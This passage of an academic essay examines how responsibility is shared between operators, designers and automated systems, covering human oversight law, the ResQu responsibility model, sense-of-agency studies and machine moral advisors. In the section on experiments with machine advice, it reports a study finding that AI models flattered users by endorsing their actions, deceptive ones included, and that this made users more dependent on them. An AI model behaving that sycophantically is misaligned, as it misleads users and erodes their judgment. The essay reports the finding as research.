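How the organisation responds to mistakes then matters a great deal. Longo uses Sie's distinction between three cases: an operator who was overloaded or not competent, one who broke a rule he should have followed, and one who reasonably disagreed with the rule itself. An overloaded operator needs help or better equipment, and a reprimand would be unjust. The operator who disagreed may have found a fault in the rules. Reviewers can distinguish these cases only if they have a record of both what happened and the reasons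 available to the operator at the time.

One could object that this view makes responsibility too easy to assign. A competent driver can still end up in a moral crumple zone, and an organisation can hold regular reviews in which junior staff explain themselves to managers who never have to explain anything. Managers must explain themselves to junior staff too. In Longo's example, engineers answer for how accurately the display conveys uncertainty, operators for when they step in, commanders for the purpose and acceptable risks of the mission, and the organisation for training and procedures. This division seems to need the ability rule as well, because otherwise operators could still have to answer for things that only the engineers could change.

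### Human oversight as a legal duty

Lawmakers have often responded to automation by requiring human supervision. One motive is that lawmakers and professional bodies want a specific person to answer for certain decisions, whether or not a machine could make them well. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, calls this accountability anchoring. A doctor who signs a diagnosis takes responsibility for it in a way that software producing the same words does not. But a signature can also make someone accountable for a decision they had no real chance to judge, so a legal safeguard can produce a moral crumple zone.

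Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most prominent example. It covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including some that dispatch emergency services or prioritise patients for emergency care. The duties for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. Providers will have to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes and leaves cars and civil aircraft largely to their own safety laws, so Article 14 does little directly for the drone operator or the driver.

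Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as effective only if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The overseer must understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to take it. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Longo, citing Sarah Sterz and her co-authors, adds that overseers also need self-control and suitable intentions. A tired dispatcher might lack self-control, and one whose bonus depends on speed might not have suitable intentions.

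Human approval can be a formality when the operator has too little time to check each decision. Suppose a dispatcher has to approve 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift. Even without breaks, she has only 48 seconds for each. If checking one properly takes three minutes, she can check at most 160 and will have to approve the rest without a proper check, but her name will be on all 600 decisions. Longo reports Ben Green's argument that requiring a human in the loop can encourage this kind of rubber-stamping and shift responsibility from designers and institutions to frontline staff.

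An organisation can test whether an overseer is really checking a machine's decisions by inserting known errors among the ordinary cases and counting how many the overseer catches. This is a better test than counting how often the overseer overrules the machine. An overseer who never does so may be inattentive, or the machine may have been right every time, while one who often does so may be making good decisions worse. The organisation could also compare the harm that occurs with and without the overseer, although it would need a safe way to do this, such as a simulator.

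Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight often needs several layers. A radiologist can correct a report about one patient's scan as it comes in. Someone else has to review results across many patients, because a system can slowly become less accurate without any single report looking wrong. A compliance officer can then require changes that a radiologist has no power to order. This division makes the radiologist's job more manageable, since she no longer has to detect faults that show up only across hundreds of scans.

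Appointing someone to oversee a system that nobody can oversee effectively may be worse than having no overseer. Managers may deploy the system more readily because a person is nominally in charge, and they will have somebody to blame when it fails. For the Patriot batteries, a more honest policy would have been to give operators enough time and information to decide whether to fire, or to switch off automatic firing where friendly aircraft were likely. Otherwise, the commanders who chose to leave automatic firing on should have accepted responsibility for what it shot down.

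## How much operators contribute and how responsible they feel

A dispatcher who approves 600 recommendations in a shift may change hardly any of them. Researchers can estimate her causal contribution, or how much difference she makes to the outcomes, and ask her how responsible she feels. Neither measure is enough to determine whether she is morally responsible when a decision turns out badly. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder contributes to the neighbour's fall from it without deserving blame, and a mother may feel responsible for her child's illness even though she could not have prevented it.

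### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to express an operator's causal contribution as a share between 0 and 1. They ask how uncertain the outcome remains for someone who already knows everything the machine detected, concluded and selected. If that person can predict the outcome with certainty, the operator's share is 0. If knowing the machine's output is no help at all, the share is 1. The formula is

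share = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and the machine carry out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H stands for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The vertical bar means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty that remains about Z for someone who knows all the machine's variables.

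When the machine gives a single recommendation, Y, and the operator's choice, X, determines what happens, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X). Suppose that the software recommends sending an ambulance at once for half of the calls and putting the caller in a queue for the other half. The dispatcher departs from the recommendation at random 5 per cent of the time. Both outcomes are then equally common, so H(X) is 1 bit, and the remaining uncertainty is

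H(X | Y) = −0.05 × log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 × log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.216 + 0.070 = 0.286

Her share is therefore about 0.29. It is much larger than 5 per cent because entropy measures how hard her choices are to predict, not how many recommendations she overrides. The same calculation gives these shares for other rates:

| How often she departs from the recommendation | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
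| 5% | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

A dispatcher who ignores the screen and tosses a coin has a full share. A dispatcher who always does the opposite of what the software recommends has a share of 0, because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her choice. A dispatcher who thinks carefully about every call and always agrees with the software also has a share of 0, as does one who approves everything without reading it.

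Douer and Meyer intend the share to measure only the operator's unique contribution, and the careful dispatcher's calls would have ended the same way without her. But she would have stopped a bad recommendation if one had come. Like an automatic brake in a car whose driver brakes for herself, she is a back-up that never had to act, and people install such back-ups for good reasons.

### Why a good machine leaves the operator a small share

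Douer and Meyer applied their model to a simplified weapon system that classifies each object it detects as a target or not. The operator has separate information about the object and decides whether to attack. They assumed that he combines the two sources perfectly, knows how reliable the machine is, and agrees with its designers about how bad each kind of mistake would be. His share falls below 20 per cent if the machine is more than twice as good as he is at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if it is more than three times as good.

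A low share can come from sensibly relying on the better source, as this operator does, rather than from laziness. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile", since the person may have a duty to decide but very little influence over the result.

The operator's share rises when he and the designers disagree about values. If the machine is three times as good as he is, his share rises from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when his threshold for attacking differs from the machine's by a factor of more than ten. For example, an operator who thinks killing a civilian is far worse than the designers assumed will follow the machine's advice less often, even though the machine is better at recognising targets. Moral disagreement is therefore one way a person can still contribute a lot alongside a superior machine, as long as he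 has the authority to act on it.

This model also gives the operator the same share whether the weapon waits for his approval (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) or attacks unless he vetoes it (level 6), because the information is the same in both cases and the model leaves out time. That omission is serious for a Patriot missile crew with ten seconds to veto. If the crew cannot decide in time, the weapon fires at level 6 but not at level 5.

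Douer and Meyer then tested the model on 60 students in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). In a simulated factory, the students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed how a computer had classified the item. The study used two versions of the light, one correct for about 87 per cent of items and the other for about 69 per cent. The task was harder for half of the students, who saw good and defective items that were more alike.

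| Student's ability | Computer's ability | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The model's predictions were fairly good except for students with low ability and a good computer, who relied on themselves far too much and would have done better by following the light every time. A second experiment with 30 students had almost the same result, with a human share of 43 per cent where the model predicted 12. These students contributed more than a rational operator would have, which made the results worse, so designers should not treat a larger human share as a goal in itself.

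Douer and Meyer also compared the measured shares with how much the students thought they had contributed. Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the averages were closely correlated (0.94), though the students were asked about their reliance on the computer, not about blame. A question closer to responsibility was whether a human aided by such a system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, the average answer on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.9 for the weaker computer. For the better one, it was 5.0 among the more able students and 4.3 among the less able. The students thought a good computer reduced a person's responsibility, but not nearly as much as it reduced the predicted share.

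### A single accident

An average over many decisions is little help in investigating a single accident, so *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds two measures for single events. The first compares the operator's view of the situation with the views she would have formed from the machine's information alone and from her own information alone. The closer her view is to the one based on the machine's information, the smaller her share of responsibility. The second measures how reasonable her action was by comparing its expected benefit, given what she knew, with that of the best available action.

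They give the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion in 2011 through one trader's unauthorised dealing. The bank had failed to act on a warning from its own systems, and its chief executive resigned. If such systems mostly raise false alarms, ignoring a warning may be reasonable even when the warning turns out to be correct. This measure comes closer to moral responsibility than the others because it depends on what people knew, but somebody still has to decide how to value the possible outcomes. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) also considers what each party knew and the expected cost of making the decision differently.

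When a car brakes on its own, Douer and Meyer count the driver's contribution as zero. That is true of the braking itself, but an investigator would also want to know whether the driver's inattention had made it necessary.

Another model, by Chockler and Halpern, handles back-ups differently. As Douer and Meyer explain it, a person's causal responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before her action made the difference. If a driver brakes in a car that would otherwise have braked for her, N is 1, because only the automatic brake would have to fail, so her score is one half. In a car without automatic braking, it would be 1. Even if the score measures causation well, Frankfurt's argument implies that people should not halve their praise for her just because her car has automatic braking.

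### The sense of agency

People usually feel that they control their actions and the results, a feeling psychologists call the sense of agency. Psychologists can measure it by asking people about it or by using intentional binding, an effect in which people judge the interval between a movement and its result to be shorter when the movement is deliberate than when it is involuntary. A longer estimate may therefore indicate a weaker sense of agency.

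Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods with 13 people who supervised a simulated aircraft. When another aircraft appeared on the flight path, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, enter it and engage it. Each participant worked at four levels of automation:

1. The participant chose the heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to engage it.
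2. The computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it.
3. The computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant pressed the button.
4. The computer did everything while the participant watched.

A message 0.75 to 2.25 seconds later showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. Their estimates grew longer with each increase in automation, except at the shortest delay. They also rated their own part in causing the manoeuvre lower.

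At the third level, nothing happened until participants pressed the button, so they could have prevented every manoeuvre. Yet they felt less like the cause of the manoeuvres than when they had chosen the heading themselves. Operators whose job is to approve a machine's suggestions have the same kind of control, and the result suggests that this control feels rather weak.

The feeling was accurate, however, because participants did contribute less as the computer did more. The timing results for the fourth level are also hard to compare with the others, because participants had no button to press and judged the interval from a light and a sound instead. None of the 13 had particular expertise in controlling aircraft, so an experienced pilot might feel differently about an autopilot she has used for years.

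Orders can have a similar effect. The review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people felt less agency when they acted on coercive instructions than when they chose freely. The people who gave the orders also felt less agency than when they acted themselves. So when a commander orders a drone operator to fire, both may feel less responsible than either would after deciding and firing alone, though it doesn't follow that either is less responsible.

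People can also feel more in control without having any more control. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people working with automation felt more in control of an object when it responded to their actions in a way unrelated to the task. A designer could use this effect to keep operators engaged, or to make them feel in charge of a machine they can't influence.

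These feelings matter partly because they affect how operators act. *Rethinking personhood and agency* cites psychological research in which people were often more willing to tolerate harm when they saw the outcome as another agent's doing. An operator who thinks "the system decided" may check its next recommendation less carefully, and he is responsible for that lapse.

### Choosing among six actions, or one

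Feeling in control of an aircraft differs somewhat from feeling responsible when it crashes. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked people directly about feeling responsible for a crash. They recruited 280 people online and analysed the results of 274, who each oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations, such as bad weather. In each situation, the participant watched a video of the flight, during which a sound signalled a problem. Ten seconds after the sound, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. The participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

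A simulated AI system greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one action to choose from. In nine situations, the system was designed to be accurate, so the correct action was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, because Faas and colleagues wanted every participant to experience at least one. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7.

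Participants with one action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause it. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among those with two, four or six actions. Participants with one action also made faster and more accurate decisions than the others, but those with two did no better than those with six.

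The improvement with one action is unsurprising, since the only button that worked was the right one. Reducing six actions to two did not help, which is more surprising. Perhaps the system removed the least suitable actions, which most participants would not have chosen anyway.

Very few people refused to choose. The paper reports 50 rejections in its breakdown by condition but 44 in its discussion, both under 2 per cent of about 2,800 decisions. Rejecting every action could not have solved the problem, so it was hardly a real alternative for someone with a single button.

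Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. The last situation gives a reason to doubt this. No action could have saved the drone, yet participants with six actions felt more responsible for the crash than those with one. The appearance of a choice seems to have been enough to make them feel more responsible. Their reaction was understandable, because they did not know that every action would fail, and a person can be at fault for choosing carelessly even when a careful choice would have ended no better. But their ratings do not measure how responsible they were.

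Faas and colleagues worry that designers might offer pseudo-choices, which make a person feel responsible without giving her any useful way to intervene. Their experiment suggests this could easily happen. An operator given such a choice might willingly accept the role of moral crumple zone and blame herself before anyone else did.

The word "responsible" is also ambiguous, since people can say that ice was responsible for a car crash without thinking that the ice did wrong. Participants rated the drone's system and its developer as well as themselves. Faas and colleagues take the answers to suggest that people treated the AI as a moral agent, but participants may have meant only that it helped cause the outcome. It is also slightly unclear whether ratings of the AI changed between conditions. According to the abstract they did not, but the results section includes a significant effect, much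 weaker than the one on participants' own responsibility.

The task was a simulation with no real consequences, and the participants were probably not used to drones or to overseeing machines. A professional who had caused a real crash might feel responsible even if she had few controls, or she might have learned to see the machine's choices as someone else's responsibility.

Faas and colleagues fear that overseers who see an AI system as a moral agent may assume its recommendations already take moral considerations into account. The 2023 review *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* noted that most research on machines and moral dilemmas examined which values to build into the machines rather than how the machines affect people's own decisions. Salatino, Prével and colleagues studied that effect in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions,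 agency, and responsibility*, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. According to Faas and colleagues, it shows that an AI system's behaviour heavily influences what people decide in morally challenging situations. Influence alone doesn't excuse anyone, since a colleague's advice can also change a person's mind. An operator who takes such advice needs some way to judge whether it is good.

### Leaving the decision to a machine

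Other people's judgments of an operator's responsibility can differ from the operator's own. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people get less blame for a failure after delegating the task to a machine. In their 2019 experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each then decided whether to use their own answers or a substitute's to determine another participant's bonus. For some people the substitute was another participant, and for others it was an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room.

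Participants also judged the person who had decided for them. They could raise or lower that person's pay by up to 40 units, worth 4 euros, and they set an amount in advance for each combination of decision and outcome. When the outcome was bad, the average changes in pay were as follows:

| Substitute on offer | After the person's own failure | After the substitute's failure |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | +7.29 | +8.26 |
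| Algorithm | +8.53 | +12.96 |

Only the difference for the algorithm was statistically significant (p = 0.041). When the outcome was good, delegating to either substitute did not significantly change the reward. Feier and colleagues concluded that decision-makers can rid themselves of guilt more easily by delegating to machines than to people.

That goes beyond what they measured, which was the pay that others awarded, not anyone's guilt. The advantage of delegating to the algorithm was worth about 44 cents. They did not directly test whether this was larger than the advantage of delegating to a person, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ. Participants also did not seem to exploit the advantage. About 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to another person, a difference that could easily be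 due to chance.

Experiments on this question were rare at the time. Fischbacher and colleagues had found in 2008 that people can sometimes shift responsibility to another person, and Strobel and Kirchkamp reported in 2017 that sharing a decision with a machine did not significantly change how guilty people felt. Later research on how people judge machines themselves has reached no consistent conclusion, according to *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. In the drone experiment of 2026, participants with one action felt less responsible but did not hold the developer significantly more responsible. The responsibility an overseer disclaims may therefore not pass to anyone who could have designed the system better.

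Leniency towards people who delegate to machines can be compatible with Elish's claim that operators take the blame for a machine's failures. Feier's delegators chose whether to use the algorithm, so they resemble the manager who installs a system more than the operator who has to work with it. Both effects could occur in the same accident if the manager blames the software while everyone else blames the operator.

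### Contribution and standing

Douer and Meyer's model includes the human and the machine as "equal components of the integrated system", which describes how information flows. The model has no variable for whether the people who run the system take the operator's reasons and consent into account, so it cannot show whether the operator is a mere component.

An operator can contribute a great deal to an outcome and still have low standing. A delivery driver in a van without automatic steering decides almost everything about where it goes, but his employer may still dock his pay without reading his explanation. A pilot who arms a recovery system takes no part in the manoeuvre that saves her while she is unconscious, yet the system is carrying out her plan. An operator's feelings are no more reliable a guide to her standing. A well-designed display could make her feel in charge of a system whose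 owners never listen to her, and an operator might feel like a cog even in a firm that would gladly change its rules if she complained.

Even a very small contribution from the operator can still be a useful warning. Suppose a dispatcher almost always follows the software and misses most of the errors her managers insert as a test. She is probably there to supply a signature. If her managers respond by giving her more time for each call, or by asking her which calls need a person, they take her reasons seriously. If they leave her workload alone because they want somebody to blame, they are treating her as a mere component, even if she reports in a survey that she feels fully responsible.

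To study operators' standing directly, researchers would have to collect different data, such as how often an operator's explanation reverses a penalty, how often operators' complaints change a threshold, and how many people who refuse a monitoring policy keep their jobs.

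## Whether machines can help people act better

A driver who wants to avoid hitting cyclists may still fail to see one. People who favour machines that monitor and correct their users often start from failures like this. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe three kinds: people lack information or use it badly, make judgments that conflict with their own principles, and do not always act on their judgments. As an example of the first, someone who cares about the environment may throw a cup into the wrong bin because she doesn't know what it is made of.

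Operators sometimes fail to act as they intend. A driver misses a cyclist. A dispatcher who believes that every caller deserves equal care is brisker with people who have a foreign accent. A lorry driver who knows he should stop for the night drives on for another hour. A machine that made such failures rarer would serve aims that these people already have, so the case for it does not depend on anyone else's idea of how they should behave.

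Some kinds of help leave much more to the person than others. In a car, they might look like this:

| Help | Example | What the driver still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A light shows that there is a car in the blind spot | Whether to look, and what to do |
| Questions | After the trip, a program asks why she changed lanes there | What she thinks of her driving |
| Advice | A voice recommends waiting | Whether to follow it |
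| Nudge | The cruise control starts at the speed limit | Any other speed, with a little effort |
| Refusal | The car will not start if she has been drinking | Everything except driving this car now |
| Takeover | The car brakes | Nothing about its speed until it stops |

### Outcomes, acts and agents

A machine can improve outcomes, acts, or agents. An outcome is better if, for instance, fewer people get hurt. An act is better if the person does the right thing for a reason that really supports it. An agent is better if she has become more likely to notice and respond to such reasons, including when the machine is off.

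When a car brakes for a driver who is reading her phone, the outcome is better, but she has not acted any better. If a blind-spot light leads her to wait for a motorcyclist, both the outcome and her action are better. If, six months later, she rents a car without the light and looks over her shoulder before changing lanes, she has become a better driver and, in a small way, a better moral agent.

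In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow makes a similar distinction when he criticizes drugs for moral enhancement, which means deliberately making people's motives, judgments or conduct morally better. A sedative gas can stop an assault, but nobody would say it had improved the attacker. Whisky can give a man the courage to do the right thing once, but it would give him the same courage in a bad cause. Sparrow argues that, on many accounts of morality, a person who acts for the right reasons would have acted differently if the reasons had been different. This is close to the responsiveness to reasons that Fischer requires for guidance control.

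Machines may improve people's actions more easily than they improve the people themselves. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes Nyholm's conclusion that AI can more easily enable a person to act as if she had some special form of intelligence than truly enhance her mind. For example, a dispatcher with excellent software may send every ambulance to the right place without becoming any wiser. The patients would have little reason to mind, since they need the ambulance. A better outcome can be reason enough to install a machine, but it does not show that the machine makes its users better people.

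### Information and questions

In the spring and summer of 1957, the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) reports that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating, plotting graphs and instructing an assistant how to plot them. He once spent several hours putting the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was the study's only subject and hoped he was not typical.

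Licklider proposed a close partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, while the computer does the routine work in between. He contrasted this with the large control centres of his day, where the operators mainly did what engineers had found infeasible to automate. They were, he wrote, "there more to help than to be helped". Bainbridge made much the same complaint 23 years later. Licklider thought the division of work between people and computers would determine whether operators were helped or merely filled gaps in the automation.

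He was writing about technical thinking, not morality, and he expected machines eventually to outdo the human brain in most of its functions. But his division of labour suits many moral decisions. A display on the USS Vincennes that showed how fast the airliner's altitude was changing would have helped the crew and left the decision to fire with them. A program might gather every earlier sighting of a house that a drone operator is watching and show him that children arrive at four each afternoon.

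Information is not entirely neutral, because somebody has to choose what to show. A program that gathers only the sightings of men carrying long objects would push the operator towards one conclusion, even though the decision would formally remain his. He is better protected if he can ask for the rest of the footage.

A machine can also help by asking questions. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, developed this idea as an alternative to what they call exhaustive enhancement, in which a machine makes the moral decisions and people carry them out. They give five objections to that arrangement:

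1. People do not agree on which moral theory should guide the machine.
2. Designers make errors, and so do machines.
3. A computer is not a moral agent, so it cannot really make moral decisions.
4. A fixed system would prevent moral progress. One from the nineteenth century might have preserved that century's views on slavery and women.
5. If people only obeyed, morality itself would die.

In the third and boldest objection, Lara and Deckers imagine Geoff, who grew up eating mussels and finds creatures on a beach that look like mussels but belong to an unknown species. If the creatures spoke to him as he was about to boil them, he might be moved to stop. Lara and Deckers think a computer would go on treating them as mussels, because it relies on features specified in advance and lacks the emotional sensitivity that moral judgment requires. This was more persuasive in 2019 than it is now,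 since language models can respond sensibly to cases that no programmer listed, although a sensible response doesn't show that the model was moved. The fifth objection would apply even to a machine that was always right.

The Socratic assistant would instead question its user. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara later described it as a conversational program, SocrAI, that keeps asking whether a belief has factual support, its concepts are clear, the argument holds and the conclusion is ethically sound. If a dispatcher thought people who call repeatedly should wait longest, the program might ask how many repeat callers turned out to be seriously ill, and whether she would apply her rule to an old man who calls again because he is getting worse.

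*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* explains that the assistant would not be committed to any particular ethical view. This neutrality is hard to achieve because, as *AI Moral Enhancement* points out, checking whether a judgment is ethically plausible seems to bring in some moral content. The question about the old man also implies that his condition matters more than the number of his calls. But the dispatcher can dispute a question much more easily than an order, and a human teacher's questions are not neutral either.

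Questioning takes time, so it is useless in the two seconds before a collision. It would fit best before or after a shift, as when airline crews are debriefed after watching recordings of their own lapses. It is probably the kind of help most likely to make people better agents, though also the least likely to prevent the next accident.

### An advisor that works from the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor would recommend actions based on the user's own moral principles. The user would state her principles or answer questions from which the program works them out. The program would then gather facts and recommend the option that best fits those principles. An existing app does something similar for people who want a restaurant with vegetarian dishes or humanely raised meat. The advice is always conditional on the user's principles, so the program would recommend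 a certain restaurant only on the assumption that she cares about animals.

Some users' principles may permit murder, so Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that a panel of moral experts could build basic filters into the advisor, which might, for example, never recommend killing or stealing. They accept that killing is occasionally right, but reply that such cases are rare and that users would know the advisor could not help with them. This limit would matter little to someone choosing a restaurant, but it would leave a drone operator without advice on whether to kill, which is his hardest decision.

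The advisor will sometimes recommend things that strike its user as wrong, which Giubilini and Savulescu regard as an advantage. Suppose it tells a man who considers himself a utilitarian that his principles require him to give half his income to charity. He may decide that a third is enough, or that he isn't a utilitarian after all. Philosophers call it reflective equilibrium when a person has adjusted principles and particular judgments until they fit together. If the man gives the money and has thought about why, the advice has produced a better outcome, a better act and perhaps a better agent.

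All this depends on his willingness to question the advice. A busy person may simply obey it, and after some years he may not know how to decide without it. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compared this danger to the fate of artisans who lost their skills when machines took over the work. In her view, practical wisdom comes from repeated practice in situations that call for it, and technology can take those situations away. Her examples included automated weapons and robots that care for the sick and elderly. She also thought technology could increase moral skill if people designed and used it for that purpose.

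Moral deskilling would be hard to detect, because researchers can measure a plant operator's corrections far more easily than a nurse's kindness. Some dependence is harmless, such as an engineer's use of a calculator. Dependence on moral advice is more worrying because the user needs moral judgment to notice when the advice is bad.

An advisor can also hold people to values they no longer have. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that many proposed assistants work from a given set of values, although people's values often change and people are not always aware of them. A dispatcher who filled in the questionnaire during her first week might give different answers after a year of talking to frightened callers.

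### Experiments with machine advice

There is stronger experimental evidence that people follow machine advice than that it makes them behave better. In *ChatGPT's Inconsistent Moral Advice Influences Users' Judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times whether it was right to sacrifice one person to save five, and received arguments on both sides. They showed each participant one of these arguments alongside a similar dilemma, and analysed 767 sets of answers. Participants tended to agree with the argument they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it. Yet 80 per cent said that they would have reached the same judgment without it. People who don't notice that advice has influenced them will find it hard to weigh that advice against their own principles.

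*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an October 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, examines something closer to how people use these systems. The researchers found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than human advisers did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in all. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more candid chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

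This is a serious problem for an advisor that works from its user's values, because the user may prefer a version that simply agrees with her. However, the experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they apologised. They also compared two kinds of chatbot only with each other, so they do not show whether talking to the candid one was better than talking to nobody.

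Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2024) measured conduct directly in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*. Their 1,572 participants read advice, then reported the result of a private die roll and were paid more for reporting higher numbers. Advice that encouraged lying made people lie more, whether a person or a language model had written it, but advice that encouraged honesty had no detectable effect. The language model was GPT-2, a very old model by now. A modern one might argue more persuasively for honesty, but the human-written advice to be honest did not work either.

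People may behave worse still when a machine acts for them. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues also used a die-rolling task. About 95 per cent of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16 per cent chose honesty when they could instead set a machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie. This resembles the moral buffer that Cummings described, although delegating a task differs from taking advice about it.

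Other research concerns the advisors themselves. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* builds one from several language models, and *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* examines how people perceive them. To test directly whether advice makes people act better, researchers would need to follow working operators for months, see whether they treated people better, and then take the advice away. No published experiment seems to have done this. There is good evidence that machines can influence moral judgment, but only weak evidence that they improve it.

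### Nudges and refusals

A nudge makes one choice easier or more attractive without ruling out the others. Borenstein and Arkin (2016), in *Robotic Nudges*, asked whether companion robots should nudge their owners towards being more just. For example, a robot that plays with children might look pleased when one shares a toy. Borenstein and Arkin considered robots that nudge only if the owner has asked them to, robots that nudge until the owner opts out, and robots that give the owner no way to opt out.

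A child who shares a toy to please a robot is not yet acting from generosity, but the other child still gets the toy, and the habit of sharing may later become generosity. Parents often rely on this. Adults have more reason to object to being nudged, particularly if the nudge works only while they don't notice it. Suppose a dispatcher's screen puts the callers who have waited longest at the top. If her managers explain why, she can agree with the policy or argue against it, but otherwise she may assume that the callers at the top are the most ill.

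A machine can refuse to carry out what a person has decided. The best-known proposal of this kind is Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" for military robots, software placed between the decision to attack and the weapon. It represents the laws of war and the rules for a mission as prohibitions and obligations, and it permits an attack only if some obligation requires it and no prohibition forbids it. Arkin developed it for robots that select their own targets, but a similar device could block an operator's order to fire.

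Arkin argued mainly that robots do not suffer from the fear, anger and stress that lead soldiers to commit crimes. He claimed only that robots could behave better than people, not that they would be perfect. *Risks and Robots*, by Olsthoorn and Royakkers, quotes a similar argument from a report for the US Navy by Lin, Bekey and Abney. The same George Bekey had defended the human operator's "usual cussedness" in 1969.

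Some evidence supports the premise. In a US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, fewer than half said that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17 per cent said that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. Fewer than half said they would report a colleague for unethical behaviour. Those who were angry or anxious, had lost members of their unit or had handled dead bodies were more likely to say that they had mistreated civilians.

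The survey relied on soldiers' own reports and shows a correlation, which may arise because soldiers in the most violent places had both more reasons to be angry and more chances to mistreat someone. The argument is also weaker for drone crews, whose stress has other causes. A governor would not get angry, but it can apply a rule about civilians only if something has correctly identified them, and it might classify a ladder that a man is carrying as a weapon.

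If a governor blocks an angry operator's unlawful order to attack, a family may survive, but the operator has still tried to kill them. Royakkers and van Est objected that with such devices an operator's decisions would no longer come from moral reflection, but a blocked order could also prompt that reflection. If the screen shows which rule the attack would break, the operator has a reason to look again, and a reviewer has a reason to talk to him afterwards.

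### The God Machine

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, imagined an extreme takeover in which a computer monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to murder, rape or torture, the computer changes their mind within nanoseconds or makes them forget the idea, without their noticing. It does not interfere with petty theft or tax evasion.

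Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend the claim that people would keep most of their freedom:

1. The machine never acts on someone who does not set out to do a grave wrong. Like Frankfurt's Jones, he acts freely and deserves as much praise as he would without it.
2. Someone who does set out to do such a wrong loses the ability to do a few terrible things and keeps the ability to do everything else.
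3. Laws already restrict what people are free to do. The machine goes further, because people can break laws, but preventing murder and torture is worth that loss.

The philosopher John Harris had already objected to this kind of project. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) takes his argument from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argues that someone who could not have chosen badly has not chosen the good, and that there is "no virtue in doing what you must". He thinks people should improve morally through education, wide reading and better reasoning, which leave them free to choose badly. He later called the God Machine horrific and compared living under it to selling oneself into slavery. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) asks whether anything can count as a moral enhancement if it prevents people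 from choosing to try to be good.

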